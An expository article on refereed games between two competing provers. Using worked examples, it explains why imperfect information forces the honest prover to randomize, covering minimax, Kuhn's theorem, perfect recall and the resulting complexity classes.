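# Why competing provers need mixed strategies in imperfect-information refereed games

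## Refereed games, hidden information and random strategies

In a refereed game, two provers with unlimited computing power argue before a referee whose computing power is limited. One argues that a claim is true, the other that it is false, and the referee then decides who is right. The referee could not work out the answer alone in a reasonable time and has no reason to trust either prover. The model comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Proposals to have two AI systems debate before a human judge have the same structure.

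In the late 1980s Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, in *The Noisy Oracle Problem*, described a weak verifier who consults an all-powerful oracle over lines that a malicious party can corrupt, provided that some of the oracle's messages arrive intact. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, credit them with the model and apply it to cloud computing, where a customer gives a computation to two competing providers and can trust the result as long as one of them is reliable. *Refereed Learning* (2025) applied the idea to judging black-box machine-learning models, and in one of its protocols the referee makes only one query to the function that the models try to match.

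A prover that sees every earlier move can commit to one fixed plan without losing anything. When earlier moves are hidden, an opponent who anticipates a fixed plan can often prepare against it, and the prover then gets its best guarantee by choosing a plan at random.

### The definition

A question is a string of symbols x of length n. The *language* L is the set of all strings for which the right answer is "yes". The yes-prover claims that x is in L, and the no-prover claims that it is not. The honest prover is whichever of them is right. The referee may toss coins and runs in polynomial time, which means it takes at most some fixed polynomial in n steps.

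*Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) surveys a framework in which the provers talk only to the referee, and neither sees the referee's exchange with the other. The referee may pass on all, part or none of that exchange. Coins whose outcomes the referee keeps to itself are called *private coins*.

A language L has a refereed game if some polynomial-time referee meets two conditions:

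- If x is in L, there is a strategy of the yes-prover such that, for every strategy of the no-prover, the referee accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- If x is not in L, there is a strategy of the no-prover such that, for every strategy of the yes-prover, the referee accepts with probability at most 1/3.

In the definition, "there is" comes before "for every", so the honest prover needs a single strategy that works against all opponents, including one designed with full knowledge of that strategy. If the prover who is right plays badly, the definition guarantees nothing, and a liar may well succeed. In an ordinary interactive proof, by contrast, there is only one prover, and *Short Quantum Games* (Gutoski, 2005) explains that no prover can get a false claim accepted except with small probability.

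The figures 2/3 and 1/3 are a convention. Gutoski notes that the referee can play the game many times in succession and accept the majority result, which makes the error shrink exponentially in the number of repetitions. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, puts the error below one in 20,000 after 180 plays. The referee does need a gap between the two probabilities. Feigenbaum also discusses an "exact" model without one, in which the referee accepts true claims with probability at least 1/2 and false ones with probability less than 1/2, possibly only slightly less.

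The word "strategy" in the definition is still vague. Feigenbaum calls it essential that the provers may randomize, and reports that earlier attempts to build such a theory on deterministic provers were unsatisfactory. Explaining why requires a few notions from game theory.

### Strategies, and a small example

A game can be represented as a tree. At each branching point, either a player moves or chance does (for example, the referee tosses a coin), and each leaf is labeled with a verdict. An *information set* is a set of branching points that a player cannot tell apart when moving. The game has *perfect information* if every information set contains a single branching point, so that each player always knows everything that has happened so far, and *imperfect information* otherwise.

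A *pure strategy* fixes one move for every information set, so the number of pure strategies depends on the player's information sets. In an example from Sakos's *Foundations of Extensive Form Games* (2025), one player picks X or Y, then the other picks between two moves. If the second player sees the first move, it has four pure strategies, because it can respond differently to X and to Y. If the first move is hidden, the second player has only two.

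A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The player draws one pure strategy before play starts and follows it throughout. A *behaviour strategy* instead makes a separate random choice at each information set.

Now suppose that a claim is true, and that the yes-prover can defend it with argument A or argument B. The no-prover must commit to objection C or D without seeing which argument the yes-prover chose. The referee weighs the pair, tosses some coins of its own, and accepts with these (invented) probabilities:

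| | No-prover plays C | No-prover plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-prover plays A | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Yes-prover plays B | 0.5 | 0.9 |

With argument A, the honest prover can guarantee a winning probability of only 0.4, since the opponent may choose D. With B it can guarantee 0.5. Its *pure maximin*, the highest winning probability it can guarantee with one pure strategy whatever the opponent does, is therefore 0.5. This is below 2/3, even though the claim is true.

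If the honest prover instead plays A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, it wins with probability 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 against C and 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.7 against D. It now clears the threshold against either objection. It cannot guarantee more than 0.7, because a no-prover who picks C or D with equal probability limits both A and B to exactly that chance of winning.

### The value of a game

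That the two guarantees meet at 0.7 is no accident of the numbers. Write U(μ₁, μ₀) for the probability that the referee accepts when the yes-prover uses the mixed strategy μ₁ and the no-prover uses μ₀. The yes-prover wants U high and the no-prover wants it low, so the game is zero-sum: one side's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which Etessami, in *Algorithmic Game Theory and Applications*, states for every finite zero-sum game, gives a number v with

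max over μ₁ of min over μ₀ of U(μ₁, μ₀) = v = min over μ₀ of max over μ₁ of U(μ₁, μ₀).

This v is the *value* of the game. On the left, the yes-prover commits to a distribution first, and the no-prover then chooses the reply that is worst for the yes-prover. On the right, the no-prover commits first. With mixed strategies the order makes no difference, so a refereed game can be defined by its value, which must be at least 2/3 when the claim is true and at most 1/3 when it is false.

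With pure strategies the order can make a great deal of difference. Writing s₁ and s₀ for pure strategies,

max over s₁ of min over s₀ of U(s₁, s₀) ≤ v ≤ min over s₀ of max over s₁ of U(s₁, s₀).

The left end is the pure maximin, and the right end is the *pure minimax*, the lowest payoff to which the no-prover can hold its opponent with a pure strategy. In the example, the three numbers are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

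A *best response* is a strategy that does best against one given, known strategy of the opponent. The proof of the inequality uses the fact that a best response never needs randomness. Against a fixed opponent strategy μ₀, mixed or not, the result of any mixed strategy is a weighted average of the results of the pure strategies in it. An average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so some pure strategy in the mixture does at least as well as the mixture itself.

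The yes-prover loses nothing by being allowed to mix, since a pure strategy is a mixture with all its weight on one plan. Mixing doesn't help the no-prover do more harm to a fixed strategy, since its most harmful answer can be pure. Hence the pure maximin is at most v, and the same reasoning with the roles exchanged shows that the pure minimax is at least v.

A prover never needs randomness to respond optimally to a known strategy, but randomizing raises the honest prover's guaranteed chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7 because it protects against an opponent who can anticipate the prover's strategy. Suppose the yes-prover knows that the no-prover plays C 60 percent of the time and D otherwise. Argument A then wins with probability 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76 and argument B with probability 0.66, so the yes-prover should play A every time. Mixing A and B with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 would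 win with probability only 0.7. But if the yes-prover always plays A, an opponent who notices will switch to D and reduce the yes-prover's chance of winning to 0.4. If the yes-prover mixes, the opponent can anticipate at most the probabilities, not which argument will be drawn.

*Exploitability* measures how much of that protection a strategy lacks. For a yes-prover's strategy μ₁ it is

v − min over s₀ of U(μ₁, s₀),

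the distance between the value of the game and what the strategy earns against a best-responding opponent. (For the no-prover the sign turns round.) Always playing B has exploitability 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. A fifty-fifty mixture of A and B earns 0.75 against C and 0.65 against D, so its exploitability is 0.05. The optimal mixture has exploitability zero. Because the minimum runs over pure strategies only, anyone who wants to check a prover's guarantee can ignore randomizing opponents altogether.

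### Why open games need no dice

If the players see everything, each needs only one pure strategy to attain the value. The proof goes back to Ernst Zermelo and Harold Kuhn, and Etessami gives it for games with any number of players. It uses *backward induction*, working from the end of the game to its beginning. For a refereed game, it shows that there is a number v such that the yes-prover has a pure strategy that keeps the probability of acceptance at or above v against every opponent, and the no-prover has one that keeps it at or below v against every opponent.

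At a leaf there is nothing left to choose, and v is 1 or 0 according to the verdict. For a situation higher up, we assume that the claim holds for each subtree that can follow it, and we call the values of these subtrees v₁, v₂ and so on. There are three cases.

If a coin toss comes next and leads to subtree i with probability qᵢ, let v = q₁v₁ + q₂v₂ + … After the toss, each prover plays its good pure strategy for the subtree reached. The yes-prover secures at least vᵢ in each subtree i, so it secures at least v on average. The no-prover likewise holds the yes-prover to at most v on average.

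If the yes-prover moves next, let v be the largest of the vᵢ. The yes-prover can guarantee v by moving to a subtree with that value and playing its strategy there. The no-prover sees the move and plays its strategy for the subtree reached, which holds the result to at most v because no vᵢ exceeds v. If the no-prover moves next, the same argument applies with the roles swapped and the smallest vᵢ in place of the largest. Repeating this up to the root proves the claim for the whole game.

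Chance does no harm here. A referee may toss as many coins as it likes, and as long as both provers see each result before they move again, neither has a reason to randomize. (A coin that nobody has seen and that has influenced nothing yet is harmless too, since one can pretend that the referee tosses it later.)

The proof uses perfect information only once, where a player "plays the strategy for the subtree in which it finds itself", which requires the player to know which subtree it is in. In the example with arguments and objections, the yes-prover's best reply to C is A and its best reply to D is B. If it cannot see the objection, both cases fall in a single information set, and no pure strategy plays A against C and B against D. If one prover sees the other's move, pure strategies are enough for both. When the yes-prover sees the objection first, the no-prover does best with D and the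 yes-prover wins with probability 0.9, the pure minimax. When the no-prover sees the argument first, the yes-prover does best with B and wins with probability 0.5, the pure maximin.

Hidden moves do not always require randomization, though. If the entry for A against D were 0.9 instead of 0.4, the yes-prover could guarantee 0.9 by always playing A. Pure strategies become a problem when a player's best move differs between situations it cannot tell apart, and the opponent can steer toward the one where the chosen move does badly. In the extreme case, the referee decides the game by the exclusive-or of one bit from each prover. If neither prover sees the other's bit, neither has a pure strategy that guarantees any chance of winning.

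Backward induction proves that a good pure strategy exists, but finding one may take too much computation. Chess has perfect information, so either one side can force a win or both can force a draw, but, as Etessami points out, nobody knows which, because the tree is far too large to search. The provers in a refereed game have unlimited computing power by definition, so they don't face this difficulty.

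### One draw at the start, or a fresh draw at every move

Feigenbaum remarks that a pure strategy in a refereed game has exponential size, since it lists a move for every information set, and that an arbitrary mixed strategy can have doubly exponential size. It would be much more convenient if a prover could randomize each move as it plays instead of choosing a complete plan in advance.

Kuhn proved in 1953 that randomizing move by move is as good as one draw at the start if the player has *perfect recall*, meaning that it never forgets what it has seen or done. Sakos's formal version requires any two situations in the same information set to follow the same sequence of the player's own earlier moves. Under perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that leads to each possible ending of the game with the same probability, whatever the opponent does.

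To construct the behaviour strategy, let r(a) be the total probability that the mixed strategy puts on pure strategies which make move a and all of the player's own moves leading up to it. Let a′ be the player's move just before a. The behaviour strategy chooses a with probability r(a) / r(a′), or with probability r(a) if a is the player's first move. If r(a′) is zero, the player never reaches this point, so any choice will do. When these probabilities are multiplied along a path of play, all the terms cancel except the last r, which is the probability that the mixed strategy makes all the player's moves on that path. Perfect recall makes the fraction well defined. Without it, different histories of the player's own moves could lead to the same information set, giving more than one candidate for a′ and possibly different values of r(a′).

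Converting a behavior strategy into a mixed strategy is easier than the reverse, at least when play never passes through the same information set twice, as perfect recall ensures. The player makes its random choices for all information sets in advance, which amounts to drawing a pure strategy from a mixed strategy.

A second toy game shows what goes wrong without recall. The referee asks the yes-prover the same yes-or-no question twice. The no-prover, out of sight, bets on "yes" or "no". The yes-prover wins if its two answers agree and the bet is wrong. Its best mixed strategy is to draw "always yes" or "always no" with equal probability, which wins half the time against either bet. With perfect recall, it can do the same without choosing both answers in advance, by tossing a coin for the first answer and then repeating that answer.

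Suppose the prover has forgotten its first answer by the time it hears the question again. If it randomizes each answer as it goes, it says "yes" with some probability p the first time and, independently, with some probability q the second time. It beats a bet on "no" with probability pq and a bet on "yes" with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The product of these probabilities is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. A prover that chose a plan at random beforehand and wrote it down would still win half the time. Forgetting therefore halves the winning probability that a behaviour strategy can guarantee, but doesn't change what a mixed strategy can guarantee.

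Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, point out that Kuhn also proved the converse, which most textbooks leave out: if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, the game must have perfect recall. They study players who are unaware of some possible moves. Such a player cannot draw from all of its strategies at the start, because it cannot yet conceive of them all, and the equivalence then needs a further condition besides perfect recall. The classical theorem assumes that the players know the whole game, and the definition of a refereed game assumes the same of the provers.

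The difficulty of finding an optimal strategy also depends on recall. In *The complexity of two-person zero-sum games in extensive form*, Koller and Megiddo (1992) gave an algorithm that computes an optimal behaviour strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree if the players have perfect recall. They also showed that deciding whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, and that such a player's best behaviour strategy may involve irrational probabilities.

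### What the referee gains by hiding moves

If open games spare the honest prover all this trouble, a designer might wonder why anyone would hide moves. The reason is that a referee who can keep secrets can apparently settle harder questions. Complexity theorists state this in terms of a few standard classes of problems, where "polynomial" and "exponential" refer to growth with the length n of the input:

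- NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a proof of polynomial length that a machine can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the problems that a machine can solve in exponential time.
- NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which the proof may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time.

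Each class contains the one above it. Most researchers expect PSPACE to be smaller than EXP, and EXP to be smaller than NEXP, but nobody has proved either.

According to Feigenbaum, refereed games with perfect information decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, with or without a gap between the acceptance probabilities. They can decide no more because backward induction solves them in polynomial memory, though it takes exponential time. Each game lasts polynomially many moves, so a machine can search the game tree one branch at a time, storing only the current path and one running value (a best result or an average) for each position on that path.

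When the provers have perfect recall but the referee may hide moves and coins from them, the class grows to EXP. In *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) studied how the class changes when one or both provers lack information or memory. They found that the games decide exactly NEXP if only the yes-prover has imperfect recall, and coNEXP, the mirror class in which "no" answers have long proofs, if only the no-prover does.

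A prover that forgets earlier questions can be more useful to the referee than one that remembers them. Roughly, a prover that answers each question without remembering the others cannot adapt its answers to them. It behaves like an exponentially long document, either fixed in advance or drawn at random from several, and the referee can read any page of it.

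## A one-bit game under three rules about who sees what

Suppose each prover sends the referee one bit. The referee accepts the claim if the bits differ (their exclusive-or is 1) and rejects it if they match. The referee never examines the claim, so the outcome depends entirely on what the provers know about each other's bits.

The game is based on a remark by Feige and colleagues about broadcast networks, on which every message reaches everyone. They had just proved a limit on what a referee can find out on such a network if the dishonest prover always reads the honest prover's message before writing its own. They then point out that a referee who knows the honest prover speaks last can settle any question, because the honest prover can choose its message so that the exclusive-or of the two provers' messages is the right answer.

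Suppose each prover sends one bit, and the honest prover sees its opponent's bit before choosing its own. If the claim is true, the honest prover needs the bits to differ, so it sends the opposite bit. If the claim is false, it needs them to match, so it copies the bit it saw. Either way, it always wins. If the honest prover instead goes first and the opponent sees its bit, the opponent can always choose a bit that makes the honest prover lose.

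If the honest prover always speaks last, the exclusive-or game can decide any question, but only because the order of speaking already reveals the answer. The yes-prover speaks last exactly when the claim is true. A referee that has to fix the order itself learns nothing from the game. If it lets the yes-prover speak last, for example, the yes-prover wins whether the claim is true or false. The game is therefore useless as a test of claims, but it does measure how much a prover gains by seeing the other's move.

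### Neither prover sees the other's bit

Now let both bits travel to the referee privately. If the yes-prover sends 1 with probability p and the no-prover sends 1 with probability q, the bits differ with probability

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

This equals 1/2 for every q when p = 1/2, and for every p when q = 1/2. Either prover can therefore guarantee a result of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin, so the value of the game is 1/2.

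A biased coin does worse than a fair one. Suppose the claim is true and the no-prover knows p. The no-prover sends whichever bit the yes-prover is more likely to send, so the bits differ only with probability min(p, 1 − p). A yes-prover that sends 1 nine times out of ten wins one time in ten. The yes-prover's exploitability is |p − 1/2|, which is largest when it always sends the same bit. It then wins with probability 0, as it would if the opponent had read its message.

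| Arrangement | Honest prover's winning probability |
|---|---|
| The honest prover moves second and sees the opponent's bit | 1 |
| The honest prover moves first and the opponent sees its bit | 0 |
| Neither sees the other's bit, and both toss fair coins | 1/2 |
| Neither sees the other's bit, but the opponent can predict the honest prover's | 0 |

The honest prover might compute its bit from the text of the claim by an intricate cryptographic rule, so that a long list of its bits would look random. This is still a pure strategy, and an opponent with unlimited computing power that knows the rule can compute the same bit. (In the model of Feige and colleagues, cheating provers can break any cryptosystem.) Only a bit that the opponent cannot work out from what it knows gives any protection, and a fair coin gives the most protection possible.

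*Randomness for Free* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) uses the same two-by-two game to replace chance moves in games where two players move around a finite graph. Wherever a fair coin would decide between two successor positions, the players simultaneously choose a bit each, and play goes to one successor if the bits match and to the other if they differ. Either player can make this behave like a fair coin by choosing their bit at random. For n equally likely successors, each player names a number from 0 to n − 1, and the sum modulo n picks the successor. A referee without coins could therefore get random choices from two provers that distrust each other, provided that neither sees the other's number before choosing.

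This only works because the moves are simultaneous. If the players take turns and see everything, and there are no chance moves, a game with a winner and a loser always has value 0 or 1, a result Chatterjee and colleagues take from Donald Martin. So the value of the exclusive-or game is strictly between 0 and 1 only when neither prover can see the other's bit.

### Secret coins on an open network

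The referee in the exclusive-or game has no private information. Feige and colleagues show that on a broadcast network, giving the referee secret coins does not enlarge the class of questions it can settle, even though the provers must then argue without knowing what it will check.

They first show that a referee without coins can settle every question in PSPACE. Every problem in PSPACE can be encoded as the question of whether the player to move can force a win in a board game of limited length, where a player who cannot move loses. With two provers, the referee in effect broadcasts the position and asks for a winning move. The honest prover sends one if there is one and stays silent otherwise. If both provers send a move, the referee concludes that the player to move wins. If both stay silent, the referee concludes that this player loses. Both conclusions are correct because one of the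 provers is honest. If only one prover sends a move, the referee makes it on the board and asks the same question about the new position, where the other side is to move.

The referee doesn't need to know which prover sent which message, and the honest prover doesn't need to randomize. With many provers, the referee may receive several different moves at once, and following every line of play would take exponentially long. Feige and colleagues avoid this with a grid of positions that has no more rows or columns than there are provers.

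Their Theorem 2 shows that if, in every round, the adversary sees the honest prover's message before writing its own, even a referee that tosses coins in secret cannot decide any problem outside PSPACE. They prove this by building a tree of the whole conversation and showing that a machine can evaluate the tree using polynomial memory.

Let p(n) be a polynomial bound on the referee's running time. The referee tosses at most p(n) coins, so we can treat its coins as one string of p(n) bits drawn at the start. The levels of the tree cycle through the yes-prover, the no-prover and the referee, to a depth of 3p(n). Each node has a branch for every possible message, including meaningless ones. Each leaf is a complete transcript. Its value is the number of coin strings that, given the provers' messages on the path, would make the referee send exactly its own messages on the path and accept at the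 end.

The values of the other nodes follow from the leaves upward:

- a yes-prover node takes the largest value among its branches;
- a no-prover node takes the smallest;
- a referee node takes the sum.

Values add at a referee node because each coin string consistent with the conversation so far leads to exactly one next message, and so is counted in exactly one branch. A message that the referee would never send contributes zero. Both provers read the referee's message before they write again, so each can choose its best continuation separately in every branch. The value of the root, divided by 2^p(n), is the probability that the referee accepts if both provers play optimally.

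In this invented example, the referee tosses two coins, announces the first (0 or 1) and keeps the second secret. The yes-prover then broadcasts a bit, and the no-prover reads it and replies with a bit of its own. Whether the referee accepts depends on both coins and both bits. The table shows how many of the secret coin's two outcomes lead the referee to accept.

| Announced coin | Yes-prover's bit | No-prover replies 0 | No-prover replies 1 |
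|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

After an announced 0, the no-prover can bring the count down to 1 if the yes-prover sends 0, and to 0 if the yes-prover sends 1, so the yes-prover sends 0 and gets a count of 1. After an announced 1, the yes-prover sends 1 and gets a count of 2. These counts add to 3 at the referee's node, so the referee accepts with probability 3/4. Both provers follow fixed rules, although neither learns the second coin.

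### Why one tree covers true and false claims

Feige and colleagues prove that the value at the root of their tree exceeds half the number of coin strings exactly when the disputed claim is true. The yes-prover always writes before the no-prover in the tree, but on the network the honest prover always writes first, whichever side it is on.

If the claim is true, the honest prover is the yes-prover, and it writes first both in the tree and on the network. By assumption the referee can settle the question, so the honest prover convinces it with high probability against any adversary, and the root's value is above half. If the claim is false, the honest prover is the no-prover. It writes first on the network but replies to the adversary in the tree, which gives it an advantage. Since it wins with high probability even without that advantage, it also wins with high probability in the tree, and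 the root's value is below half.

This argument fails if the honest prover writes last on the network, as in the remark about the exclusive-or. For a true claim, the yes-prover then has an advantage on the network that it lacks in the tree, so the tree understates its chances. In the exclusive-or game the root would be 0 for every claim, even true ones. Swapping the two provers' levels would just make the tree wrong for false claims instead.

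A machine can evaluate the tree with the same branch-by-branch search that keeps perfect-information games within PSPACE. For each node on the current path, it stores one message and one running count, which is at most 2^p(n) and so fits in p(n) + 1 bits. Feige and colleagues put the total at the order of p(n)² bits. At each leaf, the machine can go through the coin strings one at a time, reusing the same memory. Including the nonsense messages keeps the search simple, because a machine with polynomial memory could not determine which messages an unboundedly powerful prover would have reason to send.

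### Shared beliefs

Strictly speaking, this game has imperfect information. The referee tosses its coins before the provers write, and neither prover can see the coins, which may already have influenced the referee's messages. Backward induction for games with perfect information therefore does not quite apply.

The argument still works because both provers lack the same information. Whether a coin string fits the messages so far depends only on those messages, and both provers have read all of them. For example, if the referee tosses two coins and announces only that they match, both provers rule out the same two strings and consider the remaining two equally likely. Neither can learn anything about the coins from the other's messages, because the other knows no more about them.

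We can then replace the hidden string with fresh chance moves. If N strings remain possible and M of them would make the referee send a certain message next, it sends that message with probability M/N. At the end, if A of the remaining N strings lead to acceptance, it accepts with probability A/N. For every pair of strategies, each sequence of messages keeps its probability, and so does each prover's chance of winning. The new game has no hidden state because both provers see the result of every chance move, so backward induction gives each prover a pure strategy that guarantees the value.

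The same construction works in much more general games. Novikov (2024) recalls it in *Asymptotic Value in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration* for games of unlimited length in which the players never see the state directly but receive the same signals about it. After each round, both players update their beliefs in the same way, keeping the states that fit the signal and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. By his Proposition 2, such a game has the same value as one in which the players observe everything and the state is their common belief.

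But the players in Novikov's games move simultaneously, and they sometimes need to randomize even though they share the same beliefs. In some states of his main example, the second player's optimal move is a fifty-fifty mixture of two actions. Pure strategies suffice on the broadcast network because the provers hold the same beliefs about the coins and also see each other's moves in turn. A debate has the same structure if both sides take turns writing on a transcript they can both read and neither knows more than the other about what the judge keeps private.

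### Where randomizing becomes necessary

Hiding the provers' moves from each other is enough to change the result. In the invented two-coin case, suppose that both provers see the announced coin but send their bits without seeing each other's, and that the second coin is as secret as before. If the announced coin is 1, the yes-prover still does best to send 1 every time. If it is 0, always sending 0 guarantees a count of 1, and always sending 1 guarantees only 0. Sending 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3 gives an expected count of 4/3, whichever bit the other prover sends. The yes-prover's guaranteed probability of acceptance over the whole game therefore rises from 3/4 to 5/6, which no pure strategy achieves.

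This can happen even if the provers don't move at the same time. Chatterjee and colleagues show that one can turn any simultaneous-move game into an alternating-move game with the same value by letting one player move first and hiding that move from the other. Moving second gives no advantage to a player who hasn't seen the first move.

A prover may also need to randomize when every move is public, if one prover knows something the other doesn't. Suppose the referee tosses a fair coin and shows it only to the yes-prover, who then publicly chooses to settle or press. If the yes-prover settles, the referee accepts with probability 3/4 after heads and 1/4 after tails. If it presses, the no-prover either concedes or challenges. If the no-prover concedes, the referee accepts with probability 3/4. If it challenges, the referee accepts after heads and rejects after tails.

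After heads, pressing never does worse than settling, so the yes-prover should press. If it also presses after tails, the no-prover challenges every time and the yes-prover wins half the time. If it settles after tails, then pressing reveals heads, the no-prover concedes every time, and the yes-prover again wins half the time. No pure strategy guarantees more than 1/2. But if the yes-prover presses after tails one time in three, it wins with probability 7/12 whether the no-prover concedes or challenges. The no-prover can hold it to 7/12 by challenging two times in three. This is bluffing, as in poker, and it helps because the yes-prover's public move would otherwise reveal the coin.

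Chatterjee and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which one player again sees everything and the other cannot tell two situations apart. The action that wins in one situation fails in the other, and the less informed player has no winning pure strategy. If she picks each action with probability 1/2, she succeeds with probability 1/2 on every visit. Play keeps returning to this point until she succeeds, so she eventually wins with probability 1.

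They also sort games by whether randomized strategies have an advantage. When the players move in turn and see everything, randomizing gives no advantage, as backward induction would suggest, although in games that never end a pure strategy may only come arbitrarily close to the value. With two players, randomizing can help if they move simultaneously, or if they move in turn but one sees less than the other. A single player facing only chance never needs to randomize, however little it sees, because chance follows a known strategy, and a best response to a known strategy can always be pure.

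Feige and colleagues noted that their limit depended on the provers reading each other's messages. If the referee addresses each prover separately, no prover knows what the others have sent, and the proof fails. They called it a major open question whether such a referee could decide any problem not already known to be in PSPACE, and suggested that the best place to look was a game with separate channels and private coins. According to Kol and Raz, Feige and Kilian later found that games of this kind with polynomially many rounds decide exactly the problems in EXP.

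## A one-round proof that works only if the provers are deterministic

A game with separate channels can last just one round, in which the referee sends each prover a question, gets an answer from each, and decides. Kiwi, Lund and colleagues (1995), in *Alternation in Interaction*, studied such games under rules that favor the no-prover. Before the game starts, the yes-prover fixes a deterministic strategy. The no-prover then chooses its own deterministic strategy, knowing the yes-prover's in full. Their example is a voter who questions a Democrat and a Republican in private, after the Republican has stolen the Democrat's briefing book. The Republican knows how the Democrat would answer any question, but not which question the voter asked.

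The no-prover has this advantage whether the claim is true or false. In an ordinary refereed game, the honest prover always needs one strategy that works against every opponent. Here only an honest yes-prover needs one, because an honest no-prover can read the liar's plan first and prepare for it. The abstract of the journal version, *Alternation in interaction* (2000), calls this asymmetry "crucial". For the proof system to work, the game's pure maximin value must be at least 2/3 when the claim is true and at most 1/3 when it is false.

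### How the no-prover supplies the missing answer

The construction starts from a proof with two provers on the same side. They can agree on a plan, but they cannot talk once the referee has sent its questions, so the referee can check one prover's answer against the other's. Kiwi and colleagues turn any such proof into a game between opponents. The yes-prover claims to know how two cooperating provers would convince the referee, and the no-prover disputes it. The referee then does the following:

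1. It draws a pair of questions, as the referee of the original proof would.
2. It picks one of the two at random and asks the yes-prover how the corresponding cooperating prover would answer it.
3. It sends both questions to the no-prover, which must report how the yes-prover would answer each.
4. It accepts the claim if the report contradicts the answer the yes-prover actually gave, or if the two reported answers would have passed the original check. Otherwise it rejects.

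The original check needs both answers, but the referee asks the yes-prover for only one, because the yes-prover could tailor one to the other if asked for both. The no-prover can supply the missing answer because it knows the yes-prover's strategy. Lying is risky for the no-prover because it doesn't know which answer the referee already has.

Suppose the original proof accepts true claims with certainty. If the claim is true, the honest yes-prover's answers pass the check on every pair of questions, so the referee accepts if the no-prover reports truthfully. To avoid this, the no-prover has to misreport at least one answer, and with probability at least 1/2 it misreports one that the referee can check. If the claim is false, the no-prover reports the truth, and the referee accepts only if the yes-prover's two answers pass the original check. Let ε be the largest probability of this. The referee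 therefore accepts true claims with probability at least 1/2 and false ones with probability at most ε.

### A game about three colours

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some of them. It is three-colourable if you can colour each vertex with one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Nobody knows a fast way to decide whether a graph is three-colourable in general, and every problem in NP can be translated into this one.

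This game, invented for illustration, simplifies the protocol of Kiwi and colleagues. The yes-prover claims that a graph is three-colourable. The referee picks a random edge and asks the yes-prover for the colour of one endpoint, also picked at random. It shows the no-prover the whole edge and asks how the yes-prover would colour both ends. The no-prover wins if its report matches the yes-prover's answer and gives both endpoints the same colour. Otherwise the referee accepts the claim.

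The yes-prover sees a vertex and nothing else. If it knew whether the referee counted that vertex as the first or the second end of the edge, it could answer red for first ends and blue for second ends, and it would seem to have coloured any graph at all. (The protocol in the paper does reveal this. It can afford to, because the original proof already has to withstand two cooperating provers who follow different rules.)

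A deterministic strategy for the yes-prover is simply a colouring, good or bad. Suppose the no-prover knows it. On an edge whose ends have the same colour, the no-prover reports the truth and wins. On an edge whose ends have different colours, it has to lie about one end, and its best report gives both ends the colour that one of them really has. That report matches the yes-prover's answer half the time. If a fraction f of the edges have ends of the same colour, the referee therefore accepts with probability

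½ × (1 − f).

A triangle is three-colourable, so the yes-prover can make f zero and the referee accepts with probability 1/2. The complete graph on four vertices has six edges, one joining each pair of vertices. With only three colours, two of the vertices must share a colour, so at least one of the six edges is bad. The referee therefore accepts with probability at most ½ × 5/6 = 5/12, slightly less often than for the true claim.

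Now suppose both provers can randomize, and the no-prover knows the yes-prover's probabilities but not its draws. If the yes-prover names a uniformly random colour whatever vertex it receives, any colour the no-prover reports for that vertex matches with probability 1/3, so acceptance has probability at least 2/3. Conversely, the no-prover can draw a uniformly random colour and report it for both ends of the edge. This matches the yes-prover's answer with probability 1/3, whatever that answer is, so acceptance has probability at most 2/3. Neither argument depends on the graph, so the value of the game is 2/3 on every graph with at least one edge, colourable or not.

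We can also reverse the order, so that the no-prover fixes a deterministic strategy first and the yes-prover knows it. The no-prover's strategy is then a choice of one colour for each edge, which it reports for both ends. In a triangle, each vertex touches two edges, so the yes-prover can always win by answering with a colour that neither edge has. In the complete graph on four vertices, each vertex touches three edges, and the no-prover can colour the edges so that all three colours appear at every vertex. Whatever colour the yes-prover answers then matches exactly one of the three edges.

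| Who commits | Triangle | Complete graph on four vertices | Two groups of three vertices, with every cross-pair joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-prover commits to a pure strategy, no-prover knows it | 1/2 | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| Both may randomize | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| No-prover commits to a pure strategy, yes-prover knows it | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Three-colourable? | yes | no | yes |

The last graph needs only two colours, one for each group. With the order reversed, the referee accepts it exactly as often as the complete graph on four vertices, which is not three-colourable, because every vertex again touches three edges and the no-prover can give them three different colours. Only the first row separates the three-colourable graphs from the one that is not.

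The yes-prover's best fixed colouring has exploitability 2/3 − ½(1 − f) = 1/6 + f/2, which is 1/6 on the triangle and 1/4 on the complete graph with four vertices. The yes-prover loses something even with a perfect colouring if the opponent knows it, but loses more with a bad one. The referee learns about the graph only from this difference, and a yes-prover that can toss coins avoids these losses.

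### Making the error small

On larger graphs the difference in the first row can be tiny. If a graph has 1,000 edges and its best colouring violates only one, the two acceptance probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4995. Kiwi and colleagues therefore start from a much stronger proof by Feige and Kilian (1994), in which two cooperating provers can prove any statement in NP. The chance that the referee accepts a false statement can be made as small a constant as desired. Feige and Kilian's proof relies on the theorem that NP statements have proofs a randomized checker can test by reading only a constant number of bits.

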